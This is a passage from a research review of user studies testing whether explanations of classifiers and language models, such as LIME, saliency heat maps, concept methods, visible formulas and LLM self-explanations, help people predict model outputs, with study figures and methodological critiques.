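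On film reviews, workers correctly guessed the network's output 52.2 percent of the time when the highlighted words were random. Their accuracy was 85.1 percent when LIME chose the words and 86.8 percent with a simple method that deletes each word in turn and measures the effect. On newsgroup messages, a gradient-based saliency method did best, at 79.0 percent compared with 61.6 percent for random words. When Nguyen replaced some of the saliency method's words with random ones, accuracy fell steadily. Accuracy correlated moderately with automatic scores that measure how much the network's output changes when the highlighted words are deleted.

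The results for the network's errors are the most informative. With ten random words highlighted, workers recognised only 35.5 percent of the cases in which the network had wrongly classified a positive review as negative, evidently because they were judging the review for themselves. With words highlighted by the word-deletion method, they recognised 78.1 percent.

These workers saw the explanation on the same text whose output they had to guess. The highlighted words were the ones that supported the network's output, so words such as "brilliant" and "terrific" revealed the answer. The study also had no condition without highlighting, and the random highlights may have misled people, which would have inflated the apparent benefit. Nguyen showed that people can infer an output from a list of influential words, but did not show that they can predict the output for a new text.

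Even inferring the network's output from the highlighted words was sometimes difficult. The network had learned to associate "quentin" and "clint" with positive reviews, and most workers who saw these words highlighted guessed wrong. In one message from the atheism group, the highlighted words included "seminary", "thanks" and "proofs", all of which were more common in the Christianity group. The network classified the message as Christian, but workers guessed atheism, as its content suggested. The highlighting correctly showed which words had mattered, but not which class they favored. Nguyen suggested also displaying the words that counted against the output.

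### Fake hotel reviews

People may need to experiment with a model before they can predict it. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let 173 online workers experiment with models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are right only about 60 percent of the time on this task, while both models were right on nearly 90 percent of reviews. One model was a logistic regression, which adds up a fixed weight for each word, and the other was a version of BERT, a neural language model.

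In each of 20 training rounds, a worker guessed the model's output for a review and then saw the answer. The worker then had up to three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence in its output, without changing what the review said about the stay. For example, the worker could replace "My husband and I" with "We" but could not invent rude staff. The model's confidence and the highlighted words updated as the worker typed. A test round with no highlighting followed every two training rounds, so that workers did not have to remember everything until the end. On average, a worker saw the model's response to about 225 different texts.

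Each group saw a different explanation. For BERT, one group saw LIME and three groups saw other explanations. The first of these three saw integrated gradients, which scores each word by adding up gradients along a path from a neutral starting input to the actual text. For the other two, the researchers trained a simple linear model, the "student", to imitate BERT. One of these groups saw words highlighted according to the student's weights, and the other also saw a fixed list of the 20 words that counted most towards each class.

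| Model and explanation | Outputs guessed correctly | Confidence reduced in test rounds | Outputs flipped in test rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, none | 53.1% | 5.9 points | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression, word weights | 54.5% | 8.9 points | 16.0% |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
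| BERT, student's weights | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| BERT, student's weights and word list | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

No explanation clearly improved people's guesses, even for the logistic regression, whose weights describe exactly how it works. Arora and colleagues consider this a stronger negative result than earlier ones because their participants could test the models freely. Their estimates are also more precise than Hase and Bansal's, with a 95 percent interval for LIME of −5.5 to +5.4 points, which makes a gain of 10 points very unlikely.

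Someone who judges 60 percent of the reviews correctly, and always guesses that the model agrees, would match a model with 90 percent accuracy about 58 percent of the time. The workers who saw no explanations did no better. After hundreds of observations they had apparently learned almost nothing that helped them predict either model, so it would have been hard to show a benefit from explanations on this task.

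The editing task did show differences between the explanations. People who had seen the word list reduced BERT's confidence by about 14 points more than people without explanations (interval 9 to 20 points) and flipped its output more than twice as often. About one in five of their edits used a word from the list, even in the test rounds, when the list was no longer shown. Integrated gradients helped only while the highlighting was visible, and LIME did not help. For the logistic regression, the benefit of about 3 points in the test rounds is borderline. Arora and colleagues describe it as significant at the 5 percent level, but their published interval includes zero.

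Editing requires less knowledge than prediction. A worker who remembers that BERT associates a certain word with genuine reviews can insert it to lower the model's confidence that a review is fake. To predict the output for an untouched review, the worker would have to weigh that word against all the others. The student model did this by adding up all its weights, and it matched BERT's output on 88 percent of new reviews. The student's highlights and strongest words were useful to people, but they couldn't do the sum in their heads, and those who had seen both predicted BERT's output correctly on 56 percent of reviews.

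### Visible formulas

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied the same difficulty with the apartment-price models. Their four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, varied what people saw of the model. Some saw a formula with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one with eight. Other groups knew which features the model used but did not see the formula. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment and the same model predictions, so any difference in behaviour must have come from how the model was presented.

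People with the two-feature formula were the best at estimating the model's predictions, and people with the eight-feature formula were the worst, presumably because few of them would multiply and add eight numbers for each apartment. Both results held when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

The researchers also tested whether a visible formula helps people catch the model's mistakes. Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they overpriced apartments with an unusual number of bathrooms. The researchers used the last two apartments in the test to check whether people noticed this. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

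People who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the invented apartment than people who could not, and they estimated the real apartment's selling price less accurately. People with no model estimated that selling price better than any group that had one. On ordinary apartments the model clearly helped, and participants would have done even better by copying its predictions.

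Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula, even when it showed "$350,000 per bathroom", took up so much attention that people overlooked the strange layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they knew there was a model, and those who later saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. This fits the suspicion, but other parts of the procedure had changed too. The fourth experiment tested it directly by showing some participants a note that pointed out the unusual layout. A visible formula again made people less likely to correct the model when there was no note, but the difference essentially disappeared among those who saw one.

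### Results since 2023

In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews*, Novoa-Paradela, Fontenla-Romero and Guijarro-Berdiñas (2023) repeated Hase and Bansal's forward test on a much larger scale, with 241 people recruited at their university. The model classified Amazon reviews as being about a certain brand of chocolate bar or about another product. Participants studied 20 examples and then predicted the model's decisions on ten new reviews.

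Each person saw one of three kinds of explanation. A list of words common in normal reviews lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. The five most influential words according to SHAP, an attribution method based on game theory, lowered it by 0.5 points. Prose by the language model GPT-3, which received the output but had no access to the model being explained, raised it by 0.4 points.

With about 80 people per group, the reported spread of individual results implies margins of error of roughly 3 points either way. That rules out a 5-point gain from any of the explanations, at least on these ten reviews, and makes this null result far more informative than the ones for film reviews in 2020. A weakness is that the test set, though split equally between normal and anomalous reviews, was not balanced by whether the model was right, and participants already scored 70 to 76 percent before seeing the explanations.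 Novoa-Paradela and colleagues suspect that some people judged the reviews for themselves throughout.

Participants also ranked the three explanations by usefulness. The word list came first, with an average rank of 1.6, followed by GPT-3's prose at 1.7 and SHAP at 2.1. However, participants' accuracy had fallen most after they saw the word list.

Some recent studies report very high accuracy but lack the controls needed to make it meaningful. In *INTERROLANG*, Feldhus, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a system that explains text classifiers in conversation. Participants guessed a classifier's output after requesting one or more explanations, and were right in 94.7 percent of cases involving a written justification and 91.4 percent of those involving word scores. The study had only six participants, four of whom had co-written the paper, and no condition without explanations. A written justification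 for calling a message hateful also reveals the classifier's output.

Concept-based explanations group words and passages under broader ideas, such as the taste of a beer or the service in a restaurant, and show how much each idea contributed to the output. The method in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) builds the concepts into the classifier. The classifier learns 20 concepts, measures how strongly each one appears in a text, and calculates its output from those 20 numbers alone. During training, one language model describes each concept in words, and another uses the description to mark related passages in new texts. If the marked passages differ from those the classifier used, training adjusts the concept to fit the description better.

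In the human test, 24 people predicted the model's outputs for beer reviews and news articles. Accuracy on beer reviews rose from 80.8 percent without explanations to 98.3 percent with the new method. On news articles, which had four possible categories, it rose from 70.8 to 86.7 percent. Three older concept methods also raised accuracy, by 2.5 to 16 points, but people were often less confident with them than with no explanation.

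These gains are larger than almost any in the controlled studies, but participants saw an explanation of the same text whose output they had to predict. The researchers chose texts on which each model was right 80 to 90 percent of the time, so anyone who always gave the true answer would have scored at most 90 percent. A score of 98.3 percent means that participants also recognised most of the model's errors. They could read the output from the display, which showed which class each concept favoured. The experiment shows that people understood the display, but not whether they would predict the model better on a text without one.

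### Which explanations helped, and why

LIME helped people predict the model's output for income records, but did not detectably help with film reviews. A likely reason is that every income record has the same columns, so someone who learns from one record that the model puts a large weight on "never married" can apply that to the next. Film reviews share far fewer words. Knowing the weight on "bittersweet" doesn't help with a review that doesn't contain the word, and 16 examples cover only a tiny part of the vocabulary.

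The results for BERT and the apartments fit this account. LIME's highlights changed from one hotel review to the next and did not help participants edit the reviews, while a single list of words that applied to all reviews helped a great deal. The two-feature formula also applied to every apartment and was short enough to use.

Prototypes probably helped for a different reason. Participants saw the explanation beside the original input, so they only had to judge whether the edit had changed something important, rather than work out whether a rule covered a new case.

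Knowing which features recur across inputs doesn't seem to be enough to predict a model's outputs. The word list for BERT applied to every review, and people remembered it well enough to use it in their edits, but they predicted BERT's outputs no better than people who had never seen it. If an output depends on dozens of words at once, a person may know the effects of many of them and still be unable to combine those effects into a prediction.

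## Attribution methods tested on images

Attribution methods display their scores for a photograph as a heat map, also called a saliency map. People can read a heat map faster than a list of word weights. But photographs, like film reviews, lack the fixed columns of a table, so people have to work out what the highlighted regions of different pictures have in common.

### Heat maps and plain examples

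People can learn to predict what an image model will do without any explanation of it. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) studied a model that answers questions about pictures by choosing from 1,000 answers. Its errors followed patterns. For example, when asked the colour of a small object, it might give the picture's dominant colour, and it often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed.

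Each of 280 online workers saw one question paired with 100 pictures. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. For the first 50 pictures, some workers were shown the model's result after each prediction. Nobody received feedback on the last 50, which served as the test.

| Task | No feedback | Feedback on 50 pictures | Best fixed strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
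| Will the model answer correctly? | 62.7% | about 76% | 58.3% (always say yes) |
| What will the model answer? | 21.3% | 51.1% | 31.4% (the model's most common answer to that question) |

Feedback raised accuracy by 13 points on the first task and by 30 points on the second. The researchers also tested three kinds of explanation: a bar chart of the model's confidence in its five most likely answers, without the answers; the model's attention map, which shows how much weight it gives to each part of the picture and each word of the question; and Grad-CAM. None made a significant difference, whether workers saw them throughout, only during training, or only at the test and without feedback.

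Because feedback improved the workers' predictions, the null result for explanations can't be put down to careless workers, an unpredictable model or a test too crude to detect learning. Example outputs also take almost no effort to produce, so an explanation is only worth adding if people learn more with it than from the examples alone. The explanations may still have had a small benefit that the study missed, since the 280 workers were spread over many combinations of task, feedback and explanation.

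People learned from feedback how the model behaved on every picture. For instance, they learned that it answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" rather than clock times, and that it estimated the number of people from the general layout of the scene. A heat map describes only one picture, so viewers have to find such patterns themselves.

The three explanations also differed in how much information they carried about the model's failures. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained a program to predict failures from the model's five highest confidence values, it was right 61.4 percent of the time, barely better than always saying yes. The bar charts therefore held little information that could have helped people with that task. A program given the question and the Grad-CAM map reached 73.1 percent, compared with 65 percent for one given the question and ordinary image features.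 The maps did carry information about failures, but the programs could learn from far more examples than any worker saw. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they noticed that it was easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

Heat maps may be more useful for judging a model's general strengths. Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, asked people to rank four types of question by how well a model handled them. For one model, the correlation between people's rankings and the true order was 0.61 without attention maps and 0.92 with them. For another, it was 0.76 without them and 0.81 with them, which was not a significant difference. Each group had only ten people, and the first model's larger gain may be partly due to its comparison group's low score. Even with an accurate ranking, someone could know that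 a model counts badly without being able to predict what number it will give.

### Predicting a network's mistakes

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 new pictures. Next to each test picture, participants saw 12 similar examples: six in which the network had correctly recognised the animal, three in which it had missed the animal and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw heat maps for these examples, but nobody saw one for the test picture. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output score among the pixels by working backwards through the layers.

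People with heat maps were right 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for people without them (p = 0.045). The difference is less than one picture in 14, and the published figures imply a 95 percent interval from about zero to 11 points. Showing people the network's numerical scores for the examples had no significant effect.

The network was wrong on eight of the 14 test pictures, but participants expected it to be right about two thirds of the time. Across all groups, they correctly predicted 79.4 percent of its successes, 46.9 percent of its false alarms and 36.7 percent of its misses. People with heat maps apparently predicted 49.2 percent of the false alarms and 43.8 percent of the misses. If so, nearly all of the heat maps' benefit came from pictures the network got wrong, although Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to compare types of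 outcome.

Participants also listed the features they thought the network responded to. Among people with heat maps, 83.9 percent of these were features that a map could highlight, such as legs or an outline, compared with 54.6 percent among people without maps. The maps changed what people noticed, sometimes for the worse. Contrast and lighting can also affect a network's output, but no highlighted region can represent them because they belong to the whole picture. When the network missed an animal, the map usually highlighted very little and could not show which feature the network had failed to find.

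In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) used only pictures that a computer had misidentified. They showed online workers a picture with its correct label, told them that the computer had got it wrong, and asked them to pick the computer's wrong label from five options. The other four options were random labels from the 1,000 in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some workers also saw five heat maps of the picture, made by three attribution methods.

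In the first experiment, workers chose correctly 81 percent of the time without heat maps and 73 percent with them. But the two conditions used different pictures, and most workers took part in both. The second experiment used the same 200 new pictures in both conditions, with a separate group of workers for each. Accuracy was again lower with heat maps, at 63 percent compared with 73 percent without them.

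This result is surprising because the workers saw maps of the very picture whose label they had to guess, a setup that usually makes explanations look more helpful than they are. But because the alternative labels were random, workers could choose the label that best matched something in the picture. This explains how they did so well without maps, when guessing would score only 20 percent. Seeing five maps on one page, some of them covering most of the picture in black, may have distracted people from that strategy. The experiment also did not let workers study the network's other outputs, so it provides little evidence about whether heat maps help people learn how a network behaves.

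Shen and Huang sorted the errors by likely cause. The table gives the results of the second experiment, leaving out six images whose official labels may have been wrong.

| Probable cause of the error | Pictures | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object resembles another kind of object | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| The network responded to the part of an object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| The network labelled another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
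| The network relied on the setting | 18 | 59% | 41% |

Lookalike objects account for almost all of the loss. When a network mistakes one object for a similar one, a heat map highlights the object, which the viewer was already looking at. The small gains in the second and third rows were not significant, but one would expect a map to help in those cases because it can show which part or object the network used.

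### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues compared six attribution methods on three tasks. One used a network that relied on snow or grass in the background to tell huskies from wolves. Another used leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart by shape, and the third used two fox species that a network trained on ImageNet often confused.

Besides Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, the researchers tested four methods. Saliency is the plain gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 80 slightly noisy copies of the picture. Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. Occlusion slides a patch across the picture and records how the model's score changes. The table shows utility, the ratio of accuracy with explanations to accuracy without them. Bold marks results significantly better than no explanation.

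| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

On leaves, the three methods that helped significantly raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points from a baseline of 75 percent, compared with about 21 points for Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves. Integrated gradients reached significance on leaves with a score of 1.11, while Grad-CAM and Occlusion narrowly missed it at 1.10. On foxes, no method beat the baseline of 60 percent by as much as one point. The placebo did not help comparably, so the gains on huskies and leaves came from the content of the real maps.

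Saliency was among the weakest methods for huskies but among the best for leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that the size of the relevant feature explains this. Saliency maps show raw gradients, which are noisy and break up a large area, such as a snowy background, into scattered specks. The leaf network apparently relied on veins and edges, which are fine enough for specks to mark well. Grad-CAM's maps are too coarse for veins but suit a background. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results and did not test it separately.

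*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found a similar division. The evidence for a benefit was most consistent when people had to detect a bias, such as a model's reliance on the background. No study found consistent benefits for predicting a model's output in general, and all three studies on understanding misclassified images found no benefit. Those three are not very independent, because two used the same fox task and the third was Shen and Huang's. Only 53 percent of the studies reviewed reported statistical analyses of people's performance.

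### Where and what

Colin and colleagues considered three possible reasons for the failure on foxes. One was that the maps might have been unfaithful to the network. They measured faithfulness by deleting the pixels each method ranked highest and recording how far the network's score fell. These faithfulness scores did not predict which methods helped people or explain why none helped on foxes. If anything, the more faithful methods were slightly less useful. Two other measures of faithfulness did no better.

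This doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant, because attribution methods also differ in how their maps look and how much detail they contain. Comparing methods therefore can't isolate the effect of faithfulness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing a classifier of time series (measurements plotted over time) and making their own heat maps, which overlapped with the decisive stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent. Each of 200 people saw maps with only one level of overlap and predicted the classifier's outputs on 20 training and 20 test items.

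Accuracy was lower with 70 percent overlap than with full overlap, but it did not fall further at 55 percent. The comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. Faithfulness therefore matters, but a modest improvement in it may not help people predict the classifier better. Even with perfect maps, only some participants predicted well above chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. The experiment used no pictures, and participants could see the maps during the test, so the result may not carry over exactly to the husky and fox tasks.

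In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested LIME, Grad-CAM and another gradient method on images with 166 participants. According to Baer and colleagues, the best method depended on whether quality was measured by user ratings, objective tests of understanding or mathematical metrics.

A second possible reason was that the maps were too complicated to understand. Colin and colleagues estimated complexity from how well each map could be compressed as an image file. Simpler maps were more useful on huskies and wolves, but the pattern was unclear on leaves, and the fox maps were no more complicated than the others.

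The researchers' preferred explanation is that a heat map shows which parts of an image influence a network's output, but not which features of those parts matter. A map might highlight the ears in every fox picture, but to predict the output, a viewer needs to know whether the network responds to pointed or rounded ears, to their width or to their colour. This omission matters less when the highlighted regions of the two classes look obviously different. If the map highlights snow in one picture and grass in another, the viewer can identify the relevant feature without help.

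To test this idea, they cut out the regions that each method highlighted in the two classes and measured how alike the regions looked, using a program that approximates human judgements. Similarity ranged from 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves, from 0.28 to 0.44 for leaves and from 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes. Methods tended to be less useful when the regions looked more alike, and the researchers suggested that attribution methods may stop helping above some threshold of similarity.

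The evidence for this is weaker than the overall correlation suggests. In the published scores, the correlation between similarity and utility is about −0.75 across all 18 combinations of method and task, but much of that comes from differences between only three tasks. Within a single task, the correlation is −0.97 for huskies and wolves, −0.62 for leaves and −0.31 for foxes. With six methods, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant, so only the result for huskies and wolves is significant, and on that task simpler maps were also more useful. The weak result for foxes is little evidence either way, because all the fox maps had similar scores.

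The leaf results also contradict a strict threshold. Integrated gradients highlighted leaf regions with a similarity of 0.411, higher than any score for the foxes, yet it helped people significantly. The three tasks differed in other ways too, since they did not all use the same network and people knew more about foxes than about leaves. The husky network relied on one feature that is easy to put into words, whereas the fox network distinguished 1,000 classes, and its mistakes may not follow any rule simple enough to learn from 15 pictures.

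People also do not always understand from a heat map which part of an image mattered to a network. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 online workers used heat maps to judge which of two concepts, such as the object in a photograph or a caption printed on it, mattered more to the network. They were right only 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent, even though a caption has a definite position that a map should make easy to see. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

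### Explanations that include the "what"

If missing information about the "what" caused the failure on foxes, supplying it should help. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) tested this on the same three tasks. The method takes all the pictures that a network assigns to a class, cuts them into pieces, and records the network's internal activity for each piece. It then breaks this activity into a small number of recurring patterns, called concepts. Participants see the pieces that best express each concept, an estimate of the concept's importance, and a heat map of where the concept occurs in a given picture. A version without the heat maps shows only the "what".

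In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 465 participants. Their method finds the few internal features that are enough to reproduce the network's output, then blurs parts of the picture until a feature switches off, to show participants the regions that keep the feature active. Both teams also tested ACE, an older method that groups similar-looking segments of pictures into concepts. The table gives the utility scores. The middle task used leaves in the 2022 test and otters and beavers in the 2025 test.

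| Test | Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Middle task | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| 2022 | CRAFT without heat maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| 2022 | CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| 2025 | ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 2025 | CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 2025 | VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

In the 2022 test, people with CRAFT predicted about 94 percent of the outputs on huskies and wolves, compared with 82 percent with Grad-CAM. People shown the concepts without heat maps also did slightly better than those with Grad-CAM. This supports the view that people benefit from seeing what a network responds to. But on foxes, where not having this information was thought to be the problem, people with CRAFT scored below the baseline.

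The size of CRAFT's benefit is also uncertain. The baseline scores in the 2022 test are identical to those of Colin and colleagues, so Fel and colleagues apparently compared new participants with the earlier study's baseline group. If the new participants were more able or more attentive, the comparison would favour CRAFT. Geng and colleagues recruited a new baseline group, and on huskies and wolves, people with CRAFT scored about 61 percent, compared with about 68 percent for people without explanations. They used different pictures and recruited participants from a different source, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

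VisionLogic significantly beat the baseline on huskies and wolves. On otters and beavers, baseline accuracy was already 89 percent, which limited utility to 1.12, and VisionLogic scored 1.10. People with VisionLogic made about 80 percent fewer errors than people without it. It was significantly better than ACE and CRAFT on this task, but the reported tests do not establish that it was significantly better than no explanation. Geng and colleagues also criticised the statistics of the earlier image studies. Accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so scores near that limit bunch up and violate the assumptions of the usual tests. They used rank-based tests instead.

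Their fox result is not a clean replication of the earlier one. People without explanations correctly predicted 84 to 89 percent of the outputs, compared with about 60 percent in the study by Colin and colleagues. People could not score that high on a balanced test set just by recognising the foxes, so the new set probably contained far fewer of the network's mistakes. If so, the task was easier than understanding why the network fails, and explanations had less room to help.

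The concept displays may still have been too vague, since a row of cropped fox ears doesn't show which property of the ears matters. Or the network's confusion of the two foxes may depend on too many small features for any short explanation to capture. Researchers could test these possibilities by showing all participants the same heat maps and telling only some of them, in words, which property of the highlighted region the network responds to. If the researchers couldn't name a property that predicted the network's outputs, that would itself favour the second possibility.

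## Counterfactual simulation of language models from their own explanations

Unlike a heat map, a sentence can specify whether a network responds to the width of a fox's ears or to their colour. Language models can write such sentences about their own answers, called self-explanations. Researchers test a self-explanation by showing a participant a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then asking what the model will answer to a related question. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader, even though both answers are correct.

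A model generates its self-explanation as further text, which may not describe how it reached its answer. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, checked this without a human or artificial predictor. For example, they asked a model that had rejected a job applicant to edit the CV until the model would accept it, then submitted the edited CV in a new session. Whether the answer changed as expected depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. With the largest Llama 2 model, such edits worked for film reviews but not for the other three tasks. This check covers only the edit that the model proposes, whereas counterfactual simulation tests what a reader would infer about other inputs.

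### Precision and generality

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to run this test on free-form written explanations. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes/no questions from StrategyQA, each of which requires several facts to answer. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered "yes" and explained that Morocco is mostly Muslim, that people there don't commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. This explanation implies that pork belly should also be hard to find there, but GPT-4 answered "no" when asked whether it was.

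Language models wrote the follow-up questions, because paying people to write them would have been expensive. Online workers then judged whether the original answer and explanation implied an answer to each follow-up. They could fill gaps with common knowledge but had to accept the explanation's claims, however odd. For example, if the model had written that omnivores can use chopsticks, the right prediction for whether pigs can use them was "yes". When nothing followed from the explanation, the researchers dropped the question, which left about 59 percent of the follow-ups.

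Chen and colleagues calculated two scores from the remaining questions. If x′ is a follow-up question, h(x′) the reader's prediction and f(x′) the model's answer, then

precision = P( h(x′) = f(x′) )

generality = 1 − average similarity between two follow-up questions

An explanation that mentions only Muslims and pork applies to a narrow set of questions, so its generality is low. One about everyone and all meat would apply to more varied questions. Explanations with higher generality were no more or less likely to be right about the questions they covered.

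Precision on StrategyQA averaged 80 percent and was about 5 points higher for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. It averaged 89 percent on a second task, choosing the more helpful of two replies to an online post, where GPT-4 made the predictions instead of people. Reasoning that a model wrote before its answer (a "chain of thought") was no more precise than a justification it wrote afterwards. To check that the test can detect a bad explanation, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83 to 38 percent.

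These figures don't measure how much the explanations improved prediction, because nobody made predictions without them. A reader who knew only that GPT-4 considered BLTs hard to find in Casablanca, and not why, might well have made the same guess about pork belly. Dropping the questions that an explanation doesn't cover also raises precision, as it did for the students who could decline to answer when no anchor applied.

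Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how factually correct and coherent each explanation was. Across four explanations of the same question, the correlation between these ratings and precision was only 0.012. Different people's ratings correlated at 0.39, so the ratings were not just noise. But each explanation's precision was calculated from a small number of follow-ups, on which the workers agreed only moderately, and that noise also pushes the correlation towards zero. The result is good evidence that people can't pick out predictive explanations by how convincing they seem, but weaker evidence that the ratings and precision are entirely unrelated. Chen and colleagues concluded that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make those explanations more predictive.

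### Open-ended answers

Because nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary or a piece of advice, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, asked only which pieces of information the new output would contain. A language model splits the explanation into small units, such as "the key event" or "quotations". A new article counts as simulatable if it has a counterpart for every unit. Precision is the share of units that appear in the model's summary of that article. For medical advice, the patient details in the explanation must appear in the new question, and the researchers check whether the suggestions in the explanation appear in the new answer.

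Student annotators applied this test to GPT-4 Turbo. The ranges cover explanations written before and after the output.

| Measure | News summaries | Medical suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.81–0.89 | 0.51–0.59 |
| Generality | 0.49–0.52 | 0.20–0.26 |
| New inputs that were simulatable | 74 of 76 | 52 of 90 |
| Explanations split correctly | 96% | 57% |

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain themselves better on skill-based tasks than on knowledge-based ones. But the researchers told the model to give abstract explanations for summaries and specific ones for medical answers, so these instructions partly caused the difference in generality. The high precision for summaries is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because almost any news summary mentions the key event, and a reader would expect that without seeing an explanation.

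Low precision on medical questions doesn't always mean the explanation was bad. Suppose someone has chest pain during exercise, and the model suggests a longer warm-up. If a follow-up question adds that the person has started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model should change its advice. But the follow-up keeps all the original details, so the test would count it as a failure if the model no longer suggested a longer warm-up.

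### A small gain for people

Hong and Roth added the missing baseline in their January 2026 study. GPT-4's explanations of its StrategyQA answers raised the accuracy of their 28 student volunteers only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. Average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, although some of the increase may come from seeing each question a second time.

The researchers varied how they made the follow-ups. Each row of the table is based on 100 predictions per round.

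| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| A condition reversed ("If there were a president instead of a king…") | 36% | 40% |
| Relevant facts added | 76% | 82% |
| A key term replaced ("car" by "sports car") | 76% | 80% |
| A quantity word changed ("all birds" to "some birds") | 82% | 84% |

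The changes are too small to rank the types of question, but some scores are strikingly low. People scored 36 percent on reversed conditions, where guessing would give 50 percent, so they must often have made the same wrong inference.

Participants also explained their predictions in writing, and Hong and Roth identified four kinds of case. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that the model applied again. For example, one participant read about a programme offering free or cheap school lunches to eligible pupils, and inferred how the model would answer a question about guaranteed lunches. Explanations added nothing when the follow-up was the near-paraphrase mentioned earlier.

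In other cases the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation didn't address. For instance, the model had answered that you can't replace bowling pins with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars, because Oscars have a different purpose, shape and weight. The follow-up asked about Oscars modified to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. The difference in purpose remains, but the differences in shape and weight don't, and the explanation doesn't indicate which matter more.

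Finally, a persuasive detail sometimes led people to abandon a correct prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous, but the comparison did not determine the model's answer.

Language models in the participant's role gained much more. Across all conditions, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by about 31 points and GPT-4.1's by about 15. But the models could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer, whereas people had to choose. The table shows one condition, in which GPT-4 wrote both the reasoning and the follow-up questions. The last column estimates the scores if the models had flipped a coin whenever they declined.

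| Predictor | Attempted | Correct when attempted | Correct overall | With coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no explanation | 56.6% | 84.3% | 47.6% | about 69% |
| GPT-3.5, explanation | 91.4% | 88.2% | 80.7% | about 85% |
| GPT-4.1, no explanation | 76.8% | 86.0% | 66.0% | about 78% |
| GPT-4.1, explanation | 91.9% | 88.1% | 80.9% | about 85% |

With coin flips, the gain falls from 33 to about 16 points for GPT-3.5 and from 15 to about 7 for GPT-4.1. The explanations mainly led the programs to attempt more answers, and hardly changed the share of attempted answers that were right.

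Forced guessing does not explain the whole difference between programs and people. On follow-ups written by GPT-4, people were right only 46 percent of the time without explanations, well below either program's estimated score with coin flips. It is odd that people did no better than chance, because GPT-4 had been asked to write questions whose answers a reader could confidently infer. People answered only a sample of the questions, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points.

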